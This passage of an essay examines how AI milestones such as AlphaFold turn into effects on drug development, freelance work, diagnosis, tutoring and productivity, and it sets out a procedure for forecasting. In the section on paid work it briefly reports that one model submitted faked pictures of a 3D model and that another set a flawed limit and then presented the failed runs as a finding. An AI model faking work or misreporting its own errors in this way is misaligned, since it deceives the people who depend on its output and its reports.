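where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the team placed within one ångström of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom.) If a team places 80 percent of the amino acids within one ångström, 92 percent within two, 98 percent within four and all of them within eight, it scores 92.5.

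AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins and 87 on the hardest ones. On the hardest proteins, the best median had been about 60 in 2018 and about 40 for most of the ten years before that. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results and said the problem was "in some sense" solved.

### What "solved" left out

Moult was talking about the shape of a single protein chain in one position. Proteins move, and they often change shape when a drug binds. The CASP score also counts only one atom in each amino acid, on the backbone of the chain, while a drug mostly touches the side groups. Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, pointed out that a prediction can be accurate by AlphaFold's standards but not accurate enough to show how well a drug will bind.

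Some proteins have no fixed shape to predict. Prospect cites estimates that 37 to 50 percent of human proteins contain floppy, disordered regions, many of them in proteins that control genes. AlphaFold can show where these regions are, but not what they do. It also does not explain why a protein folds as it does, because it works by recognising patterns in structures that researchers had already measured.

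In July 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released free predicted structures for 214 million proteins, nearly every one known to science. DeepMind rated 35 percent of them as highly accurate and another 45 percent as good enough for many kinds of research, which leaves about 43 million less useful. These ratings are AlphaFold's own estimates, because nobody has measured most of the structures. Ewan Birney, who had run the GeneSweep bets and was by then the institute's joint director, said it was one of the fastest shifts he had seen in science.

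### Derek Lowe's objection

Derek Lowe, a chemist who has worked for several large drug companies, praised AlphaFold but thought the headlines about new drugs were wrong. He argued in Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain* that a missing protein structure very rarely holds up a drug project. Chemists make a compound, test it on the protein or on living cells, and use the result to choose the next one. A structure may suggest ideas, but the team still has to run the tests. Later they have to find out how the body absorbs and breaks down the compound and whether it is toxic, and the protein's structure does not help with that.

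Lowe's main point was that knowing a target's shape does not prevent the most common causes of failure in clinical trials. About 85 percent of drugs that enter trials fail, mostly because the company chose the wrong target or because the drug does something harmful that nobody expected.

Ash Jogalekar, a medicinal chemist at a company that makes software for drug discovery, told Prospect that a structure does not even show how tightly a drug will bind, because moving one amino acid slightly can change the result drastically. He and Lowe both compared AlphaFold to the Human Genome Project. Lowe remembered people predicting "a gold rush of new drug targets" from the genome, and said that this had not happened.

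The comparison slightly understates the genome's value for drug development. Drugs with genetic support have since proved about 2.6 times as likely to get through trials as drugs without it, because genetic evidence helps companies choose the right target. Choosing the target is the first of the two problems Lowe named, and AlphaFold does not address it.

Researchers who build on AlphaFold have responded mainly by making programs for the steps it left out. In May 2024 DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Hassabis founded in 2021, introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how a protein fits together with other proteins, DNA or small molecules such as drugs. A year later researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion released Boltz-2, which also estimates how tightly a molecule binds. In 2022 Jogalekar had called predicting how proteins interact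 "many orders of magnitude harder" than predicting single structures, so this part of the objection was soon out of date. Lowe's point about trials, which only trials can settle, has held up better.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count of how drugs discovered with AI had done in clinical trials. Most of the team worked at the Boston Consulting Group, which had estimated in 2001 how much genomics could save drug companies. By the end of 2023, 24 of the AI-discovered drugs had completed phase 1, and 21 of them, about 88 percent, had succeeded. The team put the usual rate at 40 to 65 percent. In phase 2, 4 of 10 drugs had succeeded, which is close to the industry's usual rate.

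The phase 1 result is encouraging, but about 17 of the 24 drugs would have passed at the usual rate. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures showing that about 70 percent of all drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent phase 3. Raising the phase 1 rate to 88 percent without changing the later rates would increase a drug's overall chance of approval only from about 6 percent to about 8 percent.

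The result suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that people can tolerate, but companies usually find out only in phase 2 whether they picked the right target. The phase 2 sample is only ten drugs, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reported in July that few AI drugs had yet reached trials and that the early advantage might not last.

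The table shows some of the best-known candidates.

| Drug and company | Disease | What AI contributed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, then Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped find the molecule; the target was known | Phase 3 succeeded; FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 began in September 2026 |
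| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody; the target was known | In phase 3, with results due around the end of 2028 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | The nerve disease ALS | Chose the target | Failed in an early trial |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Chose the target | Failed in phase 2a in 2023 |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched an existing molecule to the disease | Dropped in 2025 |

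BEN-2293 failed in the way Lowe would have expected. Patients tolerated it well, but it did not relieve their itching or inflammation better than a placebo. REC-994 also appeared safe, and early scans showed a possible benefit, but it disappeared with longer treatment.

### Zasocitinib and rentosertib

No drug discovered with AI has full FDA approval yet. Zasocitinib is the closest. It is a pill that blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that more than a third of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, more than twice the share on Sotyktu, a marketed drug that blocks the same protein, though Takeda had not yet published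 detailed figures.

It is debatable whether zasocitinib is an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics assessed more than 13,000 compounds with a mixture of machine learning and physics-based simulations, which chemists were using long before AlphaFold. Peter Tummino, who heads research at Nimbus, has said he would not call zasocitinib the "first AI-approved drug", since the compound dates from 2020.

Whether zasocitinib is called an AI-designed drug matters less than which protein it targets. Geneticists had already found that people with a less active version of TYK2 are less likely to get psoriasis, and Sotyktu had shown that blocking the protein treats the disease. Nimbus thus avoided the biggest risk in drug development, which is choosing the wrong target. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, the approval will be good evidence that computers can help find a better molecule for a proven target, but it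 will not show whether AI can find the target.

Rentosertib is a better test of that. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. In a phase 2a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. But only 18 patients took the highest dose, the two figures' margins of error overlap, and the trial was designed mainly to test safety, so the benefit may turn out to be smaller or absent.

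The phase 3 trial should give a clear answer. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will receive either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the trial's registry entry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

Isomorphic Labs, the company most closely tied to AlphaFold, has plenty of money but no comparable record in patients. In January 2025, Hassabis hoped to have its first drugs in trials by the end of that year. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion in November, when it was still trying to move from building AI models to bringing medicines to the clinic, according to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026). Investors also gave Human Genome Sciences large sums around 2000, about a decade before it won its first major approval.

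### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the step that limits a whole process, however fast the other steps become. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how this limits the speed of computers, and the same reasoning applies to drugs. If a process takes T₀ years and a share p of that time becomes s times as fast, the new total is

T = T₀ × [(1 − p) + p/s].

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, says a new drug takes 12 years on average, and the discovery stage before human trials takes four of them, so p is one-third. 赵 (2026), in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*, reports that AI already saves Novartis up to two of those four years. The table shows what would happen if AI sped up discovery further and nothing else changed.

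| Speed of discovery | Discovery | Later steps | Total | Whole process faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 times |
| Twice as fast | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1.2 times |
| Ten times as fast | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 times |
| Instant | 0 years | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 times |

Even instant discovery would save only a third of the time. Making discovery ten times as fast would achieve most of that saving, and making it instant would save less than five more months.

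Rentosertib shows the same thing in practice. Insilico chose the target in 2019 and began human trials only about two and a half years later. One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well, which would mean 2029 or 2030. The drug would then have taken ten or eleven years in all, about eight of them in trials and review.

### What changes if more drugs succeed

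Amdahl's law describes how long one successful drug takes. It leaves out the failures, which use up most of the money. If companies keep N programmes going at once, each lasts T years and a share q of them succeeds, the number of approvals per year is roughly

A = N × q / T.

This is a simplification, because failed programmes usually end sooner than successful ones. Narasimhan says 8 percent of drugs that enter human trials now reach the market, and he hopes AI will raise this to 12 percent. The next table shows output relative to today's, which is set at 1, for different success rates and two development times.

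| Success rate | Output if a drug takes 12 years | Output if a drug takes 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | 1 | 1.5 |
| 12 percent | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 24 percent | 3 | 4.5 |
| 53 percent | 6.6 | 10 |

Raising the success rate from 8 to 12 percent would increase output as much as making discovery instant. The success rate also has much more room to improve, because it could in principle rise twelvefold, while discovery time cannot fall below zero. This fits Scannell's argument that better tests usually help more than additional candidates. For companies to produce drugs ten times as fast, about half of the drugs entering trials would have to work.

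But a higher success rate does not make the first drugs arrive sooner. If every programme took eight years, one that started in November 2026 would finish in late 2034. Only programmes that began by late 2028 could produce a drug by the end of 2036, unless AI also shortened the trials.

### Forecasts of an end to disease

Two leaders of AI companies expect much more than a doubling of output. In April 2025 Hassabis told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to end all disease "within the next decade or so". He reasoned that AI could cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Design is already the shortest part of the process, so this argument cannot support the forecast by itself.

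In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He was relying on AI systems that can do all of a biologist's work, including designing experiments and inventing new methods, rather than on a tool for one step, like AlphaFold. He thought that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR, and that many capable AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

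He also had an answer to the bottleneck. Trials are slow, he argued, largely because most drugs barely work and researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. The statistics support him on this. As a rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about

n = 16 / d²

patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the usual spread between patients. A drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25. Amodei cited the covid-19 vaccines, although high infection rates also sped up those trials.

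Better drugs shorten some trials much more than others. Doctors can see within weeks whether a tumour is shrinking, but to show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to wait until enough untreated people become ill, however effective the drug is. An early measurement as reliable as LDL cholesterol is for heart attacks would spare them the wait, but checking its reliability would take years.

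Like Collins, Amodei has made stronger and weaker versions of the same forecast. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay's timeline begins only when powerful AI arrives, and that its goals differ by disease. He later told *60 Minutes* that AI could make medical progress ten times as fast and might double the human lifespan, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026). In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026).

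The boldest version came on 10 November, in a video for investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the founders' letter to the same investors says only that AI is "potentially curing" such diseases. Anyone can check Amodei's forecast in 2036 because it names four diseases and a date, while the letter's claim is so hedged that it could hardly turn out to be wrong.

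Anthropic's evidence so far mostly concerns early research and paperwork. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) cites the company's prospectus, which reports that its AI model, Claude, discovered a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a tool, perhaps for gene editing. The founders also say that the company's work can cut the time needed to write trial reports from months to minutes. That is useful, but it saves only about 2 percent of the time if the reports take three months of a 12-year process. The company is also moving into drug discovery and bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million, according to pharmaphorum's *Novartis CEO joins board of "responsible" AI firm Anthropic*.

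### The drug companies' replies

Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the American drug company Eli Lilly, replied on X the day after the video came out. He wrote that Amodei's forecast would be amazing but was not likely. He thought the map of biology was still largely blank and that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. He expected steady, incremental progress. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his post in full. Gary Marcus is a harsh critic of the AI companies, but he also collected replies from people who are hopeful about AI. Among them, the cardiologist Eric Topol called the ten-year goal impossible, and Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer company, thought it more realistic that advanced cancer would become a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV.

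Narasimhan replied in an interview with the *Financial Times* later that month. He expects the average development time to fall from 12 years to 8 over the next ten years. Eight years would also be the total if discovery were instant, but his forecast covers the whole process. The two years that AI already saves in discovery would account for half of the reduction, and the rest could come from any stage. On his estimate, drug development would become only a third shorter over Amodei's entire decade.

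His main reason is that scientists understand only about 5 percent of what happens in the human body. They understand far more about code and language, he said, so AI models can learn those much better. Ricks put the known share of biology at perhaps 10 percent in a podcast interview, according to DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识* (2026). Neither figure can be a measurement, because nobody knows how much there is to learn, but the point behind them is serious. AI can learn more from existing data than people can, but if nobody has done the relevant experiment, someone has to do it and wait for cells, animals or patients to respond.

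All four men have something to gain from their forecasts. Amodei was selling shares, and Hassabis runs a company that needs investors. Ricks and Narasimhan lead companies whose business depends on drugs being hard to develop. Narasimhan's scepticism deserves some extra weight, though, because he would benefit if the optimists were right. He sits on Anthropic's board, and Novartis works with Isomorphic.

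He also said he might turn out to be too cautious if companies could convince regulators that they can predict how a drug will behave in the human body. Regulators might then require less testing, and AI could speed up the whole process dramatically. But companies would have to earn that trust by making predictions about many drugs and then running the trials to check them.

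## When AI milestones turn into effects in the world

Drug development is a severe test for AI because companies have to run years of trials before they can sell a drug. A programmer or a teacher can use a new AI model on the day it comes out. The milestones also differ, because a genome sequence is information that people had to turn into tests and treatments, while an AI model can do some of the later work itself. People who study AI disagree about how much this shortens the lag between a milestone and its effects.

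### The case for long lags

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread about as slowly as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products. In Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, the large language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product. People adopt the editor when they start making simple apps with it, and later they may change how they work.

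A benchmark score measures an AI system but not its adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption trails capability by decades, because institutions and regulators limit how fast AI can spread. One of their examples is a program designed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

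*AI as Normal Technology* puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around many small motors.

Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that anyone persuaded by that disappointment had probably misunderstood their view, which does not depend on how good the next model is. Their position is consistent, but it means that only the length of the lags, not any benchmark result, can prove them wrong.

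### The case for short lags

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the physical world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of biology in one year.

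But he expects some of these limits to weaken. For example, AI might at first have to wait for slow animal experiments, then develop a laboratory test that replaces them. It might also help to redesign clinical trials. He thinks developing a drug could then take about a year from start to finish. The main reason to doubt that AI will repeat the genome's record is that AI might weaken these limits itself, which a genome sequence could not do.

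Amodei is less convincing when he writes that new medicines, once developed, generally reach the people who need them. By 2022, the triple therapy for cystic fibrosis had reached only a small minority of patients worldwide. Habits are another obstacle, and genetic test results did little to change them. Huffington (2026), in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, cites an estimate that 80 percent of chronic disease and premature death comes from how people live.

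Other critics of the normal-technology view think that adoption is already fast. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2025 that doctors, lawyers and programmers were using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, makes many of the same arguments with newer evidence. Its author suspects that the normal-technology essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

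The period covered by Amodei's forecast begins only once there is "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that Anthropic's newest model was almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but that most jobs involve much more than that. It is therefore too early to score Amodei's forecast, but we can already examine how the lags have changed so far.

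### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, nearly all of which freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects included architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The median human completion time was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

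In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. The evaluators marked 46 percent of all the agents' submissions as poor quality and 36 percent as incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Thirteen months later, the best score had risen to 41.3 percent.

| Results published | Best system | Projects completed acceptably |
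|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 percent |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 percent |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 percent |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 percent |

The two middle figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

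Part of the improvement came from how the testers ran the models. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the July tests added a second agent that checked the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times that of the other models. The testers still needed human judges, because AI judges overrated the newer models' work by a factor of 2.5 to 3. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model.

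A simple calculation shows how a score can stay near zero and then jump. If a project has n parts, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, the chance that the whole project is acceptable is

P = pⁿ.

If a project has ten parts that must all be right, a score of 2.5 percent means getting each part right about 69 percent of the time, and a score of 41.3 percent means about 92 percent. A one-third rise in reliability on each part would therefore produce a 16-fold rise in finished projects. This is a rough estimate, because real mistakes are not independent of each other.

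Success in one field is weak evidence of success in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The same model completed about 21 percent of the freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, so completing every project would not mean that AI could do every remote job.

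The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. The output for every task would still have been sent back for revision or been useless. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its test runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

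Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason economic effects lag behind benchmarks, since somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models did not meet the standard either.

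Real freelancers were affected much earlier. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell about 7 percent for the kinds of work most exposed to chatbots. Qualifications, work history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, and hourly rate became a better one.

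When the study ended, no published score on the Remote Labor Index had passed 5 percent, so clients evidently changed whom they hired before AI could finish whole projects. But the study cannot show how the much better agents of late 2026 have affected demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, describes demand as shifting and finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, conclusions that benefit both companies.

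### Diagnosis

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system and generalist doctors worked through the same simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they settled on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from a medical journal, while doctors with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

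Those differences are large, and the emergency cases partly address the objection that the journal's puzzles are unlike ordinary medicine. But a simulated patient gives clear answers, and a generalist with a baffling case would normally call a specialist. The study also could not measure whether patients got better.

In an Oxford trial with 1,298 people, participants using chatbots identified medical conditions far less often than the chatbots did alone. The researchers gave participants written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or whatever they normally would, such as a web search. The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026) reports that the chatbots alone identified the right condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the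 control group. The chatbot users often left out important details, and the chatbots did not ask for them.

The chatbots in that trial dated from 2024, and a system like MAI-DxO, which asks its own questions, may avoid part of the problem. More than 40 million people a day already ask ChatGPT about their health, according to The Next Web. The patient safety organisation ECRI ranked misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026.

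AI seems to work better when it supports a professional in a well-defined task. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI tool that checked their notes made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. Afterwards, 3.8 percent of their patients said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other clinicians' patients, but that difference could have been due to chance.

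The MASAI trial in Sweden enrolled more than 100,000 women to test AI that helps radiologists read mammograms. The AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, and screening with it missed no more cancers than the usual method. Recruitment began in April 2021, and the researchers published the main result in January 2026. AI did little to shorten this nearly five-year process, because the researchers had to wait two years after each screening to see which women developed cancer.

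### Tutoring

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026, and they disagree.

| Trial | How students used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | Teachers led the sessions | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Available within Khan Academy's exercises | Small gains, much like those from the exercises without a tutor |
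| One American university, 30 instructors | Available to students in some sections of a course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student to about 60th from the bottom in a group of 100, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student down to about 36th. Google DeepMind reported the gain in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), and Google also makes the tutor. The gain was more than students in Sierra Leone typically make in a year, and the strongest students gained most.

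In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low found that students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that access to a tutor lowered students' grades at the university. This may be because students let the tutor do work they would have learned from, though the lower grades alone do not show this.

The trials used different tutors, ages and subjects, so the teacher's role is only one possible explanation for the difference. Still, nobody could have predicted the three results from a model's score on a mathematics benchmark.

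### Programmers and productivity

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, and their work doesn't need a regulator's approval. In early 2025 the research organisation METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

The developers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. These developers knew their own code extremely well, so less experienced programmers might have benefited more.

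METR began a larger follow-up with newer tools later that year and reported the results in February 2026. The returning developers now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought these estimates understated the speedup and decided to redesign the experiment. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back the tasks where they expected it to help most.

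The direction had probably reversed within a year, so a forecaster who relied on the first trial would have been out of date almost as soon as it was published. This was much less of a danger with drugs.

The effect on the whole American economy is harder to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 percent in a year, close to the average rate since 1947 and near the bottom of the range of the past two years. Unemployment was 4.03 percent in November, its lowest since January 2025, according to *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026).

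These figures do not rule out a useful effect. The gain in productivity from saving time is roughly

gain = share of working hours in which people use AI × share of that time saved.

If people used AI in 10 percent of working hours and it saved a fifth of that time, the total gain would be 2 percent. Over four years, that is half a percentage point a year, which ordinary fluctuations in productivity growth could easily hide. Like life expectancy, productivity statistics can rule out a transformation but fail to show a large benefit in a few occupations.

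### Forecasts that were too low

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He reports that the public and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

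Forecasters did better in an earlier check. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Forecasts were also fairly close on most of the other tests, but were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skills.

Most of these forecasts are about capability, so they resemble Collins's overcautious forecast of sequencing costs more than his forecasts about treatment. But one is about revenue, which reflects use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. By comparison, all publicly traded genomics firms together took in about $6.3 billion in 2004, four years after the boom.

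Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slow does not hold for AI in general, because customers have paid for AI sooner and in larger amounts than most forecasters expected. But revenue does not measure what those customers gained. A school that pays for an AI tutor its students seldom use counts as much toward revenue as a school whose students learn from it.

### When the output is the product

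Lags are shortest in fields where the AI's output is itself what people wanted. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means it wrote every step in a language that a computer can check. Once the checker accepts the proof, mathematicians have the result and don't need to run a trial. Prenatal DNA tests spread quickly for a similar reason.

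| Field | What the AI produces | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A proof that a computer can check | Very little |
| Freelance work | A drawing, video or report | A client has to accept it |
| Software | A change to a program | Testing, review and fitting it into the rest of the code |
| Tutoring | Explanations and exercises | Teachers have to plan lessons around it, and students have to use it |
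| Diagnosis | A likely disease and a list of tests | Trials, approval, and changes to how doctors work |
| New drugs | A candidate molecule | About eight years of trials and review |

Benchmarks are most informative in the fields at the top of the table, because there the test is nearly the same as the real task. In fields further down, they measure a smaller share of what a real-world effect requires.

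The same output can also be finished for one use but need more work for another. A proof is finished as mathematics when a proof checker accepts it, but an engineer who wants to build something with it may still have years of work ahead.

### A procedure for forecasting

A forecaster can apply this to a new milestone in five steps:

1. Name the outcome that matters, in terms that someone could measure.
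2. List everything that still has to happen between the milestone and that outcome.
3. Estimate how long each step will take, and how likely it is to succeed if the earlier ones have.
4. Mark the steps that AI speeds up, and shorten only those.
5. Set a date, and say which evidence will settle whether the forecast was right.

If the steps follow one another, the total time is

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ,

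where t is how long a step takes now and s is how many times faster AI makes it. This extends Amdahl's law to many steps. The chance that the whole sequence succeeds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The second formula can mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each, or roughly 2 percent overall, but Trump won the nomination. The stages were not independent, because a candidate who survives the first few is probably stronger than he seemed. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance of each step assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded, and should look for routes that skip some steps.

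### A worked example

Microsoft's diagnostic system is a suitable case because the milestone is recent and its effects are not yet known. The outcome to forecast could be routine use, with proven benefit, of an AI system that suggests questions, tests and diagnoses in American emergency departments. This outcome would count as reached if such a system had reduced missed or delayed diagnoses in a randomised trial and a national survey had shown that at least a tenth of emergency departments use one.

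All the numbers in the table are illustrative guesses that no one in the debate has proposed. Each column shows how long a step takes with any help from AI, and its chance of success.

| Step | Does AI speed it up? | Short lags | Middle case | Long lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a version for real patients and hospital records | Yes, greatly | 3 months, 98% | 6 months, 95% | 1 year, 90% |
| Try it in a few hospitals | A little | 3 months, 95% | 9 months, 85% | 1 year, 80% |
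| Run a randomised trial | A little, more if the benefit is large | 1 year, 80% | 2.5 years, 50% | 4 years, 40% |
| Get regulatory clearance | A little | 6 months, 95% | 9 months, 85% | 2 years, 80% |
| Reach a tenth of emergency departments | Hardly at all so far | 1.5 years, 80% | 3 years, 60% | 10 years, 60% |
| All steps | | 3.5 years, 57% | 7.5 years, 21% | 18 years, 14% |

Counting from December 2026, the middle case would succeed around the middle of 2034. If the durations are as likely to be too short as too long, only about half of the successes would come by then, so the chance of success by that date is about 10 percent rather than 21 percent.

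The middle case probably makes the trial look too risky, because other companies are sure to build similar systems. If three companies each ran a trial with an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent,

and the overall chance would rise from 21 to 36 percent. The real figure should lie somewhere between, since the systems might all fail for the same reason.

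The last step accounts for 8.5 of the 14.5 years between the shortest and longest totals in the three columns. A better model would do little to shorten that step unless it also helped hospitals connect it to their records, train their staff and settle who is responsible for a mistake. Amodei expects AI to help with this work, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to determine how fast it happens.

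Doctors can also bypass most of the steps in the table today by typing a difficult case into a chatbot, which requires no trial or purchase by their hospital. If the outcome were only that a tenth of doctors had consulted an AI about a diagnosis, the lag might already be over, but evidence that patients benefit will take longer.

The forecaster can start checking the lag estimates before 2034. The first successful trial would finish around the middle of 2028 with short lags, in the autumn of 2030 in the middle case, and at the end of 2032 with long lags. If no hospital has begun such a trial by the end of 2028, the short-lag column is wrong about this milestone, no matter how well the next models score on simulated patients.
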